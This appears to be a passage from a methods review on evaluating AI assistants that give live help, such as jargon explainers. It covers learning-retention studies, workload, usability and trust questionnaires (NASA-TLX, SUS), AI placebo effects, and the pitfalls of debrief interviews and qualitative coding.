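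In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, with or without AI, and then took an unaided test. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and a smaller gain remained a week later. They did not rate their own knowledge any higher, so they learned more without noticing. AI access also made students more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could have inflated that score but would not by itself explain the gain a week later.

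Guidance may also affect how much people learn with AI. In a statistics course described in *Beyond Access* (2026), students with guided AI did no better during practice than students with unrestricted AI or none. On the last of three quizzes taken without help, the guided students scored 23 percentage points higher than students without AI, with a confidence interval from 5 to 39. The comparison was exploratory, and the 14-point gap on the final exam could be due to chance.

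Most long-term evidence is observational. The news site The Decoder describes a study that followed more than 26,000 secondary-school students in central China for 30 months. Students who used AI got better homework grades, but their exam scores fell by up to 24%, and the full gap on entrance exams took about two years to appear. The study did not assign AI use at random, so students who relied on it may have differed in other ways, such as losing interest in school.

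*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that the experiments so far do not establish a durable loss of skill, and cites a 2024 study that found an immediate benefit from assistance and no later decline. Much of the disagreement makes sense given what the AI replaced in each study. In the fractions experiments, it could do the task people were supposed to practise, whereas in Contractor and Reyes' study it could explain a topic that students knew little about. A jargon explainer is closer to the second case, since looking up a definition is rarely the skill a listener wants to build. But the lecture-notes study suggests that even an accurate explanation can leave people with less to think through for themselves.

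### When unaided performance matters

Some help is meant to be always available. If a listener has a sidebar that defines terms in every meeting, testing whether they could follow a meeting without it is of little use, because that situation seldom arises. They still need to remember what the meeting was about afterward, so it is fair to quiz them on the content without the sidebar.

*AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) recommends specifying what a learner should be able to do later, and then measuring that. In one of its examples, a student leaves the arithmetic to a tool to concentrate on why an equation applies. A fair test would allow a calculator and ask why the equation applies. If the course is meant to teach arithmetic, a test that allows a calculator would not measure whether the student learned it.

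Unaided skill also matters when people need it to learn something else or to notice the assistant's mistakes. Calculators can handle fractions, for example, but Liu, Christian and colleagues argue that students need fractions to understand algebra. People can also lose help that seemed permanent, as users of Claude Fable 5 did for 19 days. Even a short interruption could be serious for a doctor who has come to rely on AI to spot disease.

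If an assistant improves performance when it is present and worsens it when it is absent, its net effect depends on how often people have to work without it. People do better on average if the assistant is available for more than L/(G + L) of their tasks, where G is the gain with help and L is the loss without it. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people with AI solved 77% of the practice problems, against 68% for those without, and later scored 3 points lower on the unaided test. If those averages are accurate, the break-even point is 3/(9 + 3), or a quarter of tasks. This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious and assumes that the loss does not grow over time. Neither assumption is safe for a skill that people need mainly in emergencies, because they may go months without practising it.

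## Questionnaires about effort, usability and trust

Researchers ask participants to rate how tiring an assistant was to use and how much they would want to use it again, because a comprehension test can't measure either. These ratings take only a minute or two to collect, but they can rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the help.

### How the NASA Task Load Index works

The usual questionnaire about effort is the NASA-TLX, and StopGap's developers used an adapted version. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland (1988) drew on 16 experiments to develop the original. In these experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations, people had rated ten possible sources of workload. The finished questionnaire has six scales.

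After a task, the participant rates it from 0 to 100 on each scale. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher number means a heavier load on every scale.

The participant also compares the six scales in pairs, 15 in all, and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the participant picked it, from 0 to 5. The table gives one person's answers.

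| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking the task took | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the person felt | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | How well they did (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work | 65 | 3 | 195 |
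| Frustration | How irritated or discouraged they felt | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | | 280 | 15 | 900 |

The weighted score is 900/15, or 60. The raw score is the unweighted average of the six ratings, 280/6, or 46.7. The weighted score is higher because this person gave high ratings to the scales they considered most important.

Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons, and NASA's own app lets them turn that step off. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, tested the effect of skipping it by having 20 people rate a chart-reading task and then rate the questionnaire itself. The seven people who answered the full version took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 for the ten who gave only ratings, and they found the questionnaire more frustrating (a median of 70 against 40). The full version's weighted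 average was 65.3 but its raw average was 51.8, so a weighted score from one paper is not comparable with a raw score from another.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo recommend the full version because the weights show what made a task hard for each person. They suggest putting all 15 pairs on one page to make it less tedious. But Hart herself, in a later review that they quote, found that the raw score was more sensitive than the weighted one in some studies and less or equally sensitive in others. She concluded that "it seems you can take your pick".

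The weights also have a flaw. *Weight watchers* points out that anyone who answers the pairs consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top scale then always counts for a third of the score and the bottom one for nothing, even if the person thinks two of the scales matter equally.

For live help, a bigger problem is that either score can hide a trade-off. Suppose an assistant lowers this person's mental demand by 12 points but raises their frustration by 12. The raw score does not change, and the weighted score falls by 3.2 points, which looks like a small improvement. A developer who saw only these scores would not learn that the assistant had become more frustrating. Publishing all six averages is therefore worthwhile, even if the researchers run their main test on the overall score to avoid testing six things at once.

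### Dropping scales, rewording them, and using the index at all

Researchers often alter the questionnaire. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a study of how people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks, left out physical demand and used a seven-point scale. Leaving out physical demand is understandable for desk work, but it raises the raw score in the table from 46.7 to 54, although the task is the same. Researchers can still fairly compare two conditions that use the same five scales, but not their scores with those in other papers. An assistant on a headset or smart glasses might also increase physical demand, which the shortened questionnaire would not measure.

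*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) kept all six scales but reworded them for doctors. The question about mental demand uses connecting patient data as an example, and the one about physical demand uses clicking and scrolling. Such examples make the questions easier to answer, but they may also lead people to think of some kinds of work and overlook others, such as the extra work of checking whether the AI's advice is right.

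Pahr and Di Bartolomeo accept that a researcher may care about only one scale of the NASA-TLX, such as mental demand. They argue that this researcher can draw conclusions about mental demand but not about overall task load, and has no reason to cite the NASA-TLX.

Other critics doubt the index even in its original form. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* examines whether combining the ratings is mathematically meaningful. Averaging them treats ten points of frustration as equal to ten points of mental demand, and a step from 20 to 30 as equal to a step from 70 to 80, but respondents need not use the scales that way. Matthews (2019) suggests that workload ratings may describe how people see themselves, which is only loosely related to how they process the task. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, reviewed CHI conference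 papers that measured mental workload and found severe problems in how researchers had applied the concept. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), some scholars suspect that using the index has become something of an academic tradition.

de Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, offers a partial defence. On his account, workload is largely an "operational" concept, meaning that the measuring procedure itself does much to define it. A score can then be useful without corresponding to some quantity in the brain. This is a reasonable defence of comparing two versions of an assistant on the same task, where the score mainly has to move when the work gets harder. It is a poor defence of altered questionnaires, because if the procedure defines workload, a different procedure measures something else.

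Even an unaltered index is an imperfect way to evaluate live help. People fill it in after the task and give one rating for the whole task, so two badly timed interruptions in ten minutes may not show up in the rating if the rest was calm.

### Usability and trust

The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke developed in the 1980s, measures how easy a system is to use. It has ten statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, for example that the person would like to use the system often. The even-numbered ones are unfavourable, for example that the system is cumbersome. The score is

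2.5 × [sum of (rating − 1) for the odd statements + sum of (5 − rating) for the even ones].

Each of the ten statements in the System Usability Scale contributes 0 to 4 points, and the sum is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score from 0 to 100. Someone who answers 4, 2, 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, 3, 4, 2 gets 15 points from the odd statements and 15 from the even ones, for a score of 75. The score is not a percentage. The average system scores about 68, and by a common rule of thumb 70 to 85 is good and anything higher is excellent.

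Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements protects against people who agree with everything. A person who answers 4 throughout scores only 50. But some people overlook the change of direction and answer the unfavourable statements the wrong way round, so a newer German version makes all ten favourable. This reduces those mistakes but gives less protection against people who agree with everything, since a person who answers 4 throughout scores 75.

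A high SUS score shows that people found the assistant easy to use. A jargon explainer could score well even if its definitions were wrong, as long as users didn't notice.

A standard questionnaire on trust is the *Checklist for Trust between People and Automation*, from 2000. Participants rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Five of the statements express distrust, such as that the system is deceptive. Researchers usually reverse the scores for those five and then average all 12. Studies with little time can use shorter scales.

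More trust is better only if the assistant is trustworthy, and people can rely on an assistant more without reporting more trust in it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before it answered. Each person received three answers, two of which broke one of the stated requirements, for example by proposing a two-week delivery when the deadline was one week.

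People who had answered the questions were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7) and felt that the assistant understood their requirements better. They also accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group, and spent less time reading them. The two groups' ratings of mental demand and of three items from a short trust scale did not differ significantly. Those who had answered the questions had some reason to be more satisfied, because the questions let the assistant match their preferences, and fewer of them later asked for changes to suit their taste. But a study that used only questionnaires would have found the higher satisfaction and missed the increase in accepted faulty answers.

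Researchers also write their own questions. Song and colleagues, for example, asked ParseJargon's viewers how confident they felt in their understanding. A single question can address exactly what the study is about, and it adds only a few seconds to a session. But nobody knows how people would normally answer it, so a rating of 4.3 has little meaning without a comparison.

### Checking that a questionnaire works

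A questionnaire is *reliable* if it gives consistent results. With several questions on the same subject, researchers usually check whether people who score high on one also score high on the others. The most common measure is Cronbach's alpha. If a questionnaire has k questions with similar variances and their average correlation is r, alpha is about

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Six questions with an average correlation of 0.3 give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.72, just above the conventional minimum of 0.7. Ten questions with the same average correlation give 0.81, so a long questionnaire can look reliable even when its questions are only loosely related.

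In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, a study of a computer mouse, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) calculated alpha for both main questionnaires and found about 0.90 for usability and 0.69 for the NASA-TLX. The lower figure is not necessarily a defect, because a task can be mentally demanding without being physically demanding, but it is another reason to look at the six scales separately. Researchers cannot calculate alpha for a single question. They could instead ask it again a few days later, but people may feel differently by then.

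A questionnaire can be reliable without being valid. Answers to ten questions about whether an assistant is fun would probably be consistent with one another, but they would not measure usability. To check validity, researchers can test whether workload ratings rise when they make a task harder, or whether a new usability scale correlates more strongly with established ones than with measures of something else. Language experts reviewed the wording of the all-favourable German SUS, which was then tested in two studies with more than 1,100 people.

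Few studies of live help have the resources for that, and many researchers skip even the easier checks. Von Felten and colleagues note that improvised measures are still common in human-computer interaction research. Zheng and colleagues found no established scale for whether an assistant is aligned with what its user wants, so they wrote three statements based on earlier theory. Responses to only one differed significantly between their groups. The NASA-TLX itself does poorly by modern standards, scoring 38% on a checklist for how developers should build and test a scale, according to the HRI Scale Database's entry *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), from George Mason University. It fails, for example, the requirement of at least ten people for every question in the first draft.

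### Expecting the AI to help

Even a well-tested questionnaire records what people believe, and people often believe that AI will help them before they have tried it. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, 2022) tested whether this belief alone could change people's ratings. They had people unscramble words online and told some of them that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them, although there was no AI and the difficulty never changed.

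In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 369 people and analysed data from 255, mainly because others had failed questions about the instructions. They told one group that nothing would adapt, another that the puzzles would respond to their errors, and a third that an AI would read their stress from a webcam. The group told that the puzzles would respond to errors expected to do better than the group told that nothing would adapt, and afterwards rated its own performance higher. The supposed webcam system had no significant effect on expected or self-rated performance. All three groups solved about 70% of the puzzles and gave nearly the same workload ratings.

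The second experiment was within-subject, and its analysis included 75 of the 100 people recruited. Everyone attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with it and 21 without it. Afterwards they still rated their performance higher with the AI, although they had solved 61.2% of the puzzles with it and 60.8% without. Workload was higher with the imaginary AI (71.8 against 66.8), but not significantly.

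People who expected a larger benefit from the AI tended to solve more puzzles with it, relative to their own results without it (a correlation of 0.28). Expectations may therefore affect some people's performance, but the researchers did not randomly assign individual levels of optimism, and average performance did not change.

If a flattering description can raise ratings, a warning might lower them. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* with 66 people, and analysed data from 64. Participants identified letters that flashed on a screen, once with an AI supposedly on and once with it supposedly off. The researchers told about half of them that the AI would improve their performance and reduce stress, and the others that it was unreliable and had made people perform worse and feel more stressed.

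Both groups expected to do better with the AI. Their guesses before and after the task averaged 142 points out of 200 with it and 130 without it. This time they also performed slightly better with it, responding in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and answering correctly 90.1% of the time instead of 89.4%. People sped up by more than that, 23 milliseconds, between the first and second halves of the session, probably from practice. Workload ratings did not differ. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, so a more convincing story might have had a larger effect.

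Kloft and colleagues then gave only the negative description to 90 people online. Half of them had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. That group was still mildly optimistic about their overall performance (4.6 on a scale where 4 is neutral), but no longer expected more correct answers with the AI. Careless reading may explain some of the negative description's apparent failure to lower expectations.

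In von Felten and colleagues' study, 28 people used the same ordinary computer mouse three times. The researchers described it once as a normal mouse, once as a mouse with predictive AI, and once as a mouse that an AI adjusted using a sensor on the user's other hand. People's expectations rose from 3.6 out of 7 for the normal mouse to about 5.6 with either AI description. Their speed, accuracy and workload ratings did not change significantly. Usability scores were 83.2 for the normal mouse, 82.7 for the "predictive" mouse and 73.3 for the "sensor" mouse. These differences were not significant in the test that suited the data best. In interviews, however, some people called the "predictive" mouse smoother and faster.

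These experiments give more reason to distrust questions such as "Did you do better with the AI?" than the NASA-TLX, whose scores did not clearly change in any of them. But all three tested imaginary help with simple tasks, and expectations may matter more when a real assistant shows something on the screen.

Researchers can measure expectations with one question before the task, or add a placebo condition. For a jargon explainer, they could show everyone the same generic definitions but tell half the viewers that an AI had chosen the definitions to suit their background. If that claim alone raised ratings, some of the benefit of real personalisation would be in doubt. Such a study involves deception, so participants need a full explanation afterwards.

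### Politeness and novelty

Participants may also want to please the researcher, especially if they know who built the assistant. In 450 interviews in Bangalore, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012, *Yours is Better!*) asked people to compare two pieces of technology. When the two were identical, people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the one they believed the interviewer had developed. When the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator, they were about five times as likely to prefer it. They preferred the interviewer's version even when the researchers had made it obviously worse.

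The effect is probably smaller when the participants are the researcher's colleagues, but they have their own reasons to rate the tool generously. A team can reduce the problem by having someone else run the sessions, collecting ratings anonymously, and not revealing which tool is its own. The last measure helps little when the baseline is no assistant at all.

Novelty can raise ratings too. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Rutten and Geerts in which people rated how attractive and pleasant two touch devices were, and the ratings depended largely on how new the devices seemed. Most people in studies of proactive help have never used such an assistant, so their enthusiasm in the first hour may not last. A one-hour study can't separate novelty from lasting appeal, although researchers can ask participants how new the assistant felt.

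### When ratings and performance disagree

The developers in METR's study believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The opposite can also happen. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to solve short coding tasks, either alone or with one of seven language models. The models are long out of date, but the study is still a useful example because it measured both opinions and speed.

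| Model | Change in time per task, compared with no AI | Helpfulness (1 to 10) | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 4.2 | 9% |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 3.3 | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 5.1 | 15% |

Programmers rated the larger CodeLlama model as less helpful than the smaller one and accepted fewer of its suggestions, but they worked faster with it. The saving was 64 seconds, against about 400 seconds per task without AI, and is not significant by itself (p = 0.12). The evidence is somewhat stronger for the chat versions, where people with the larger model finished tasks 23% faster than those with the smaller one (confidence interval 3% to 39%).

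The low ratings reflected real problems. More than half of the comments on the larger model's automatic suggestions complained about a lack of context, and its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. Participants seem to have noticed these problems more than the time they saved. Each participant also used only one model, so those who gave the larger model a low rating could not compare it with the smaller one. Companies can easily collect acceptance rates, but the study gives good reason not to treat them as a measure of productivity.

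Siyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, found a different kind of disagreement. Users of a business software platform answered two sets of eight certification questions, with ten minutes for each set. They had a standard AI assistant for one set and a version that adapted its answers to their expertise for the other. Three experts finished without using the assistant, which left 13 participants.

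People answered 62.0% of the questions on which they had consulted the assistant correctly with the personalised version, and 58.1% with the standard one. They also felt less rushed and more successful with the personalised version. But their average rating of mental demand rose from 5.00 to 5.31, and that of frustration from 3.69 to 3.84. The raw workload score, which averages all six scales, fell from 4.11 to 4.04, so reporting it alone would have hidden both increases.

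With 13 people, these numbers are very uncertain. The rise in mental demand amounts to four extra rating points across the group, and the rise in frustration to two, so one or two people could account for either. Still, the personalised assistant could plausibly have caused both increases, because it was slower and gave novices longer answers, which is unwelcome in a timed exam. When four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without time pressure, they found the personalised one more helpful in 79% of cases. If the same answers can be a burden during an exam and welcome afterwards, ratings from a relaxed laboratory session may not show how helpful an assistant would be in a live meeting.

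Higher mental demand is also not always bad. People with the personalised assistant more often worked out the answer from what it told them, rather than finding it stated directly. A student might learn more that way, but someone in a hurry would rather be given the answer.

### What only the user can report

Ratings are still worth collecting in their own right, because effort, annoyance and willingness to use a tool are real outcomes that only the user can report. A programmer who finishes no sooner with an assistant but is less tired at the end of the day has benefited in a way that completion times don't measure. Users are also likely to switch off an assistant that raises their scores slightly but irritates them.

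Ratings are better evidence of feelings than of understanding or speed. Someone's own answer is the best evidence of how frustrated they felt, even if expectations or a bad mood influenced it. But people can only estimate whether they understood more or worked faster. The chatbot users, for example, rated their understanding highly but scored poorly. Researchers could have measured these results directly.

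Willingness to use an assistant again falls somewhere in between, because participants commit to nothing by saying they would. A researcher with ten spare minutes can test it by giving participants one more task and letting them choose whether to have the assistant on.

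## Debrief interviews

A questionnaire can show that people found an assistant frustrating, but usually not which moment frustrated them or what they were trying to do at the time. To find out, most researchers interview participants after the tasks.

### How researchers run the interview

Most debrief interviews are *semi-structured*. The interviewer asks everyone the same main questions but can follow up on an interesting answer. In the guide that Liu and colleagues published for StopGap, the interviewer asks participants to compare the benefits of watching with and without the explanations, then to compare the difficulties, and then to say which they preferred and why. Asking about difficulties in both conditions makes it easy for people to criticise the tool.

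In the guide, the interviewer also reminds anyone who paused the video which term they had reached and asks why they stopped. *Guided Reality* replayed a recording of the session, which gives people many more such reminders. But people watching themselves may work out a likely reason for what they did, as a stranger could, and sincerely report it as a memory.

The timing of interviews matters too. In *MeetMap*, Chen, Yap and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that helps people diagram a meeting while they talk, and interviewed participants for ten minutes after each of three conditions. ParseJargon's viewers had one optional interview at the end of their second session, so they had more to forget or mix up. But frequent interviews lengthen sessions (Chen and colleagues' took about 150 minutes) and can alert participants to what the researchers care about before the next condition starts.

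An alternative is to have people *think aloud*, saying what is on their mind while they work. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that this captures thoughts while they are still in short-term memory, and that it does not change how people think as long as they only voice what they were already attending to. However, people under a heavy mental load tend to fall silent, so researchers may learn the least about the hardest moments.

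Thinking aloud also suits some tasks better than others. A programmer can talk while typing, but someone who talks during a lecture will miss some of it. Liu and colleagues call their StopGap study a think-aloud study, but in their script they only invite participants to say whatever is on their mind.

### What the scores missed

StopGap's average workload ratings hardly changed, apart from effort. In the interviews, however, participants described how the cards had distracted them from the talk. One heard the speaker use technical terms and expected a card for them, but none appeared, and they were "watching it and waiting for that to happen" instead of following the video. Another glanced at a definition of "therapeutic", realised they knew the word, and felt they should have kept listening. A third had to remind themselves to watch the video and not just read the cards.

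Other remarks concerned understanding. One participant could not look up a term without StopGap because they did not know how to spell it. A typed test would not reveal this problem with on-demand help. Another had confused "pathogenesis" with "photosynthesis" and noticed only because of a card. One metaphor misled a participant by comparing a medical problem to malfunctioning factory machines that make harmful products. The participant thought one could throw away the waste and wait for the machines to recover, and so missed how serious the problem was.

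In the ParseJargon study, the strongest complaints were about the generic version, which defined more than 20 terms per talk. One viewer called it "annoying", and another found it "offensive" because it treated them as if they knew nothing. The questionnaire had no item about feeling insulted, and a low helpfulness rating could not distinguish a condescending definition from one that was just useless. The difference matters to developers because people may tolerate a few useless definitions but switch off a tool they find condescending.

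Song and colleagues changed ParseJargon in response to the interviews:

| What viewers said | Viewers (of 7) | What the researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| They wanted more control over which terms appeared | 6 | "Like" and "dislike" buttons that influence later choices |
| They wanted to go back to earlier definitions | 4 | A glossary that stays open throughout the meeting |
| They sometimes had too little time to read | 3 | A minimum display time of seven seconds for the latest term |

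A few remarks are enough reason to make changes this easy, but the changes may not help. For example, rating definitions takes attention, which these viewers were short of.

### From transcript to theme

Reading 24 transcripts of hour-long interviews is too much to take in at once, so researchers usually condense them through *thematic analysis*. They attach short labels, called codes, to passages and then group related codes into broader themes. Liu and colleagues began with broad categories from their interview guide and developed more detailed codes from four transcripts. After the team discussed and revised this list of codes, or *codebook*, one researcher coded the remaining transcripts and another reviewed the coding.

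A researcher might code the remark about "therapeutic" as "definition of a known word" and the one about expecting a card as "waiting for a card". Liu and colleagues discuss both under the theme that people value personalisation. They put the participant who kept reading the cards under a different theme, about sharing control between the user and the system. Another team could reasonably have grouped all three under "divided attention" and concluded that the cards should be less conspicuous rather than better chosen.

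Researchers disagree about whether to check for this by measuring how much independent coders agree. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes two positions. In reflexive thematic analysis, researchers rely on their own interpretation to analyze the data, so agreement is the wrong test, and they should instead document how they reached their reading. In codebook analysis, coders are supposed to apply fixed definitions in the same way, so they should report how often their codes matched.

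The usual measure for two coders is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders each apply the code "distraction" to 10 of 100 remarks, and they make the same decision about 90 of the remarks. By chance alone they would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. The 90% figure is misleading because most of the agreement is on remarks that neither coder called a distraction. Of the 15 remarks that at least one coder called a distraction, they agree on only five.

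Published values for agreement between coders vary widely. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), a study of beginners reading AI-generated code, reports a kappa of 0.77. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), four researchers set a minimum of 0.67 on a similar measure and scored between 0.44 and 0.62. They revised the codebook and did no better (0.42 to 0.55), so they coded together until they had a simpler codebook and a shared understanding of it. Many teams never set a minimum. *Applying Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement in Grounded Theory Studies in Software Engineering* (2021) found only five studies that stated one. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) points out that when one of the coders is an AI, agreement will look too high if a person simply accepts its labels.

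The importance of agreement between coders depends largely on what the researchers claim. A count such as "six of seven viewers felt overwhelmed" means little unless two people would count the same six. If the researchers argue that several complaints have a common cause, readers can judge that interpretation from the quotations. Agreement doesn't make a remark true in either case, since two coders can agree perfectly that a participant said StopGap helped when the participant was wrong.

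### Whether people know what affected them

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people often can't report what influenced their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, and they preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it directly.

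People also report influences that did not exist. Some students watched a short film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked what influenced them often give whatever cause seems plausible. Someone testing a tool that shows definitions might likewise say "The definitions helped me follow the talk" because it seems plausible, whether or not the definitions helped.

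They mention several weaknesses in their evidence. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting what would matter. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

Ericsson and Simon accept most of these findings but attribute them to the questions researchers asked. Many of the studies asked people to explain something they had never attended to, or asked too long afterwards. Some in effect asked participants why they had behaved differently from people in another group, which they could not remember because they had experienced only their own group's condition. Ericsson and Simon expect accurate answers when researchers ask promptly and specifically about thoughts the person actually had.

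More recent evidence suggests that people can know a good deal about their own decisions. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine listed features, then said how much each feature had counted. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. The correlation between each person's stated and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than strangers who had seen all of those choices.

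But these participants could see the features and were deliberately comparing them. Listeners don't observe their own understanding in the same way as it forms. "Why did you pause here?" is a good interview question because the participant probably had a reason in mind when they paused. "How did StopGap impact your understanding?", which Liu and colleagues also asked, is much harder. To answer accurately, participants would have to know how well they would have understood the same talk without the cards, and none had watched it that way. The question also came just before participants took the quiz and rated their own understanding, so their answers may have influenced their ratings.

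Memory can also distort interview answers. Ericsson and Simon cite research showing that people overestimate how often something happens if examples come to mind easily, so one absurd definition could dominate an interview about nine cards. Researchers can check for this if they have a fuller record. ParseJargon's viewers rated each term, and their ratings show that the complaint about the number of definitions did not rest on a few memorable cases.

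The interviewer is often one of the tool's developers. StopGap's sessions opened with a researcher explaining that "we designed and developed" the prototype. This makes participants more polite and can also affect what the interviewer asks about. A developer has more reason to ask for suggestions for the next version than to ask whether anybody needs the tool.

### Saying that one would use it

Interviewers often ask whether participants would use the assistant in their own work. In *Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?*, Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010) reviewed research on technology in general and found that stated intentions usually correlate with actual use, and that ratings of usefulness and ease of use predict it less well.

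People's stated intentions can be a weak guide to how much they will use a new AI tool. *Exploring generative AI in higher education* compared the stated intentions of about 15 students with their later use of an AI system for reading scientific literature. Intentions stated early explained between 4% and 10% of the variation in use over three later periods, and none of these results was significant. Intentions stated later explained 49% of the variation in one period, perhaps because the students knew the tool better by then. With so few students, an intention would have to explain about 26% of the variation to reach significance, so the early intentions may have been somewhat more informative than they look.

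Studies that find a closer link between intentions and use do not always record use directly. In *Understanding ChatGPT adoption among medical students*, for instance, students reported both in questionnaires, and people who like to appear consistent will give answers that match.

Participants in a one-hour study are in a worse position to predict than these students were, because they have tried the assistant only once, on material a researcher chose, and have not had to install it or remember to open it. If they say they would not use it, that is probably more informative than saying they would, because the answer is unwelcome and they often have a specific reason for it.

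### Favourable quotations after a nonsignificant result

Liu and colleagues report nonsignificant results for StopGap's effect on understanding, but in the same sentence they write that participants "elaborated on how StopGap improved their understanding", which treats the improvement as a fact.

They do something similar with workload, quoting a participant who said that StopGap helped them keep track of the video and not get distracted by big words. This participant's rating of mental demand fell from 19 without StopGap to 6 with it. But the ratings of all 24 participants fell by only 19 points in total, and 13 of those points came from this one person. The other 23 participants' ratings fell by an average of about a quarter of a point on a 21-point scale. The same person's rating for feeling rushed fell by 10 points, while the others' rose slightly on average. The quotation is probably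 sincere, but this participant's experience was far from typical.

Quotations can't establish an average benefit, however many are favourable, because researchers choose which ones to print and participants can be wrong about causes.

Debrief interviews can suggest why an effect might exist and how to look for it. One StopGap participant said that typing a question to a chatbot made them switch focus and lose a couple of seconds. A later study could test this by measuring how much of the talk people miss while searching. Remarks can also suggest why an average hardly moved, for instance because the cards helped some people and distracted others. A single remark is enough to show that a metaphor can mislead a listener, but finding out how often this happens requires statistical testing.

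Interviews are especially useful when another source has already established what happened. Chen and colleagues saw on video that, with ordinary shared notes, one person took all the notes in four of ten pairs, while the partners in the other six wrote separately. In the interviews, one participant offered a reason, saying they had not been sure whether their partner would write something down. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of AI-written code changes, states this principle and uses written comments to explain and sometimes qualify its numbers, but not to estimate how common a view is.

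Reporting how many participants made a point makes it harder to quote selectively. Song and colleagues usually give a number, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly write "some participants", which could mean two or twelve. A count is still only a minimum when participants raise a subject unprompted. Four of ParseJargon's seven viewers wanted to go back to earlier definitions, but the other three might have agreed if the interviewer had asked.

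Researchers should also look for contrary cases and label them as contrary. Liu and colleagues state in a heading that StopGap does not cause overwhelming overload, but under it they quote a participant who called StopGap "overwhelming" for anyone starting with no knowledge of the subject. The participant added that this would not apply at work, where they would already know something. That is a prediction about a different setting, but the first part of the remark may well describe the session they had just completed. A simple safeguard is to quote both the participant whose scores worsened most and the one whose scores improved most.

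Two research groups could easily interview each other's participants, so that nobody has to criticise a tool in front of its developer. If that is impossible, researchers can at least report who asked the questions. COREQ, a 32-item checklist for reporting interview studies, includes this item, along with the interviewer's relationship to the participants and the number of people who refused to take part.

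## Delay, errors, timing and motives in the laboratory

Quizzes, ratings and interviews show how people respond to the help they get during a session. In the laboratory, that help is often more accurate and arrives sooner than it would in ordinary use, and little depends on whether people use it well. Researchers usually arrange this on purpose, because a difference between two conditions is easier to explain if everything else stays the same.

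### What researchers hold fixed

Liu and colleagues prepared StopGap's explanations in advance, writing the text with ChatGPT and taking the pictures from Google because generated images had often been confusing. A subject expert then refined the explanations. This removed most of the mistakes StopGap might have made live, so the study can't show whether listeners would notice such mistakes.

Preparing the output in advance also removes the wait. *The "Huh?" Button* (2024) describes a button below lecture videos that explains what the lecturer has just said. To guarantee a quick response, an explanation was produced beforehand for every five seconds of video. This is realistic for a recorded lecture, which never changes, but explanations can't be prepared for a live meeting because nobody knows exactly what the speaker will say.

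Song and colleagues let ParseJargon's model choose and define the terms, but they used recorded talks and corrected the transcripts by hand because automatic captions are not always reliable. This let them test the choice of terms separately from the quality of the captions. In a live meeting, an assistant can't define a term that the captioning software has transcribed incorrectly, and the software probably gets technical terms wrong more often than everyday words.

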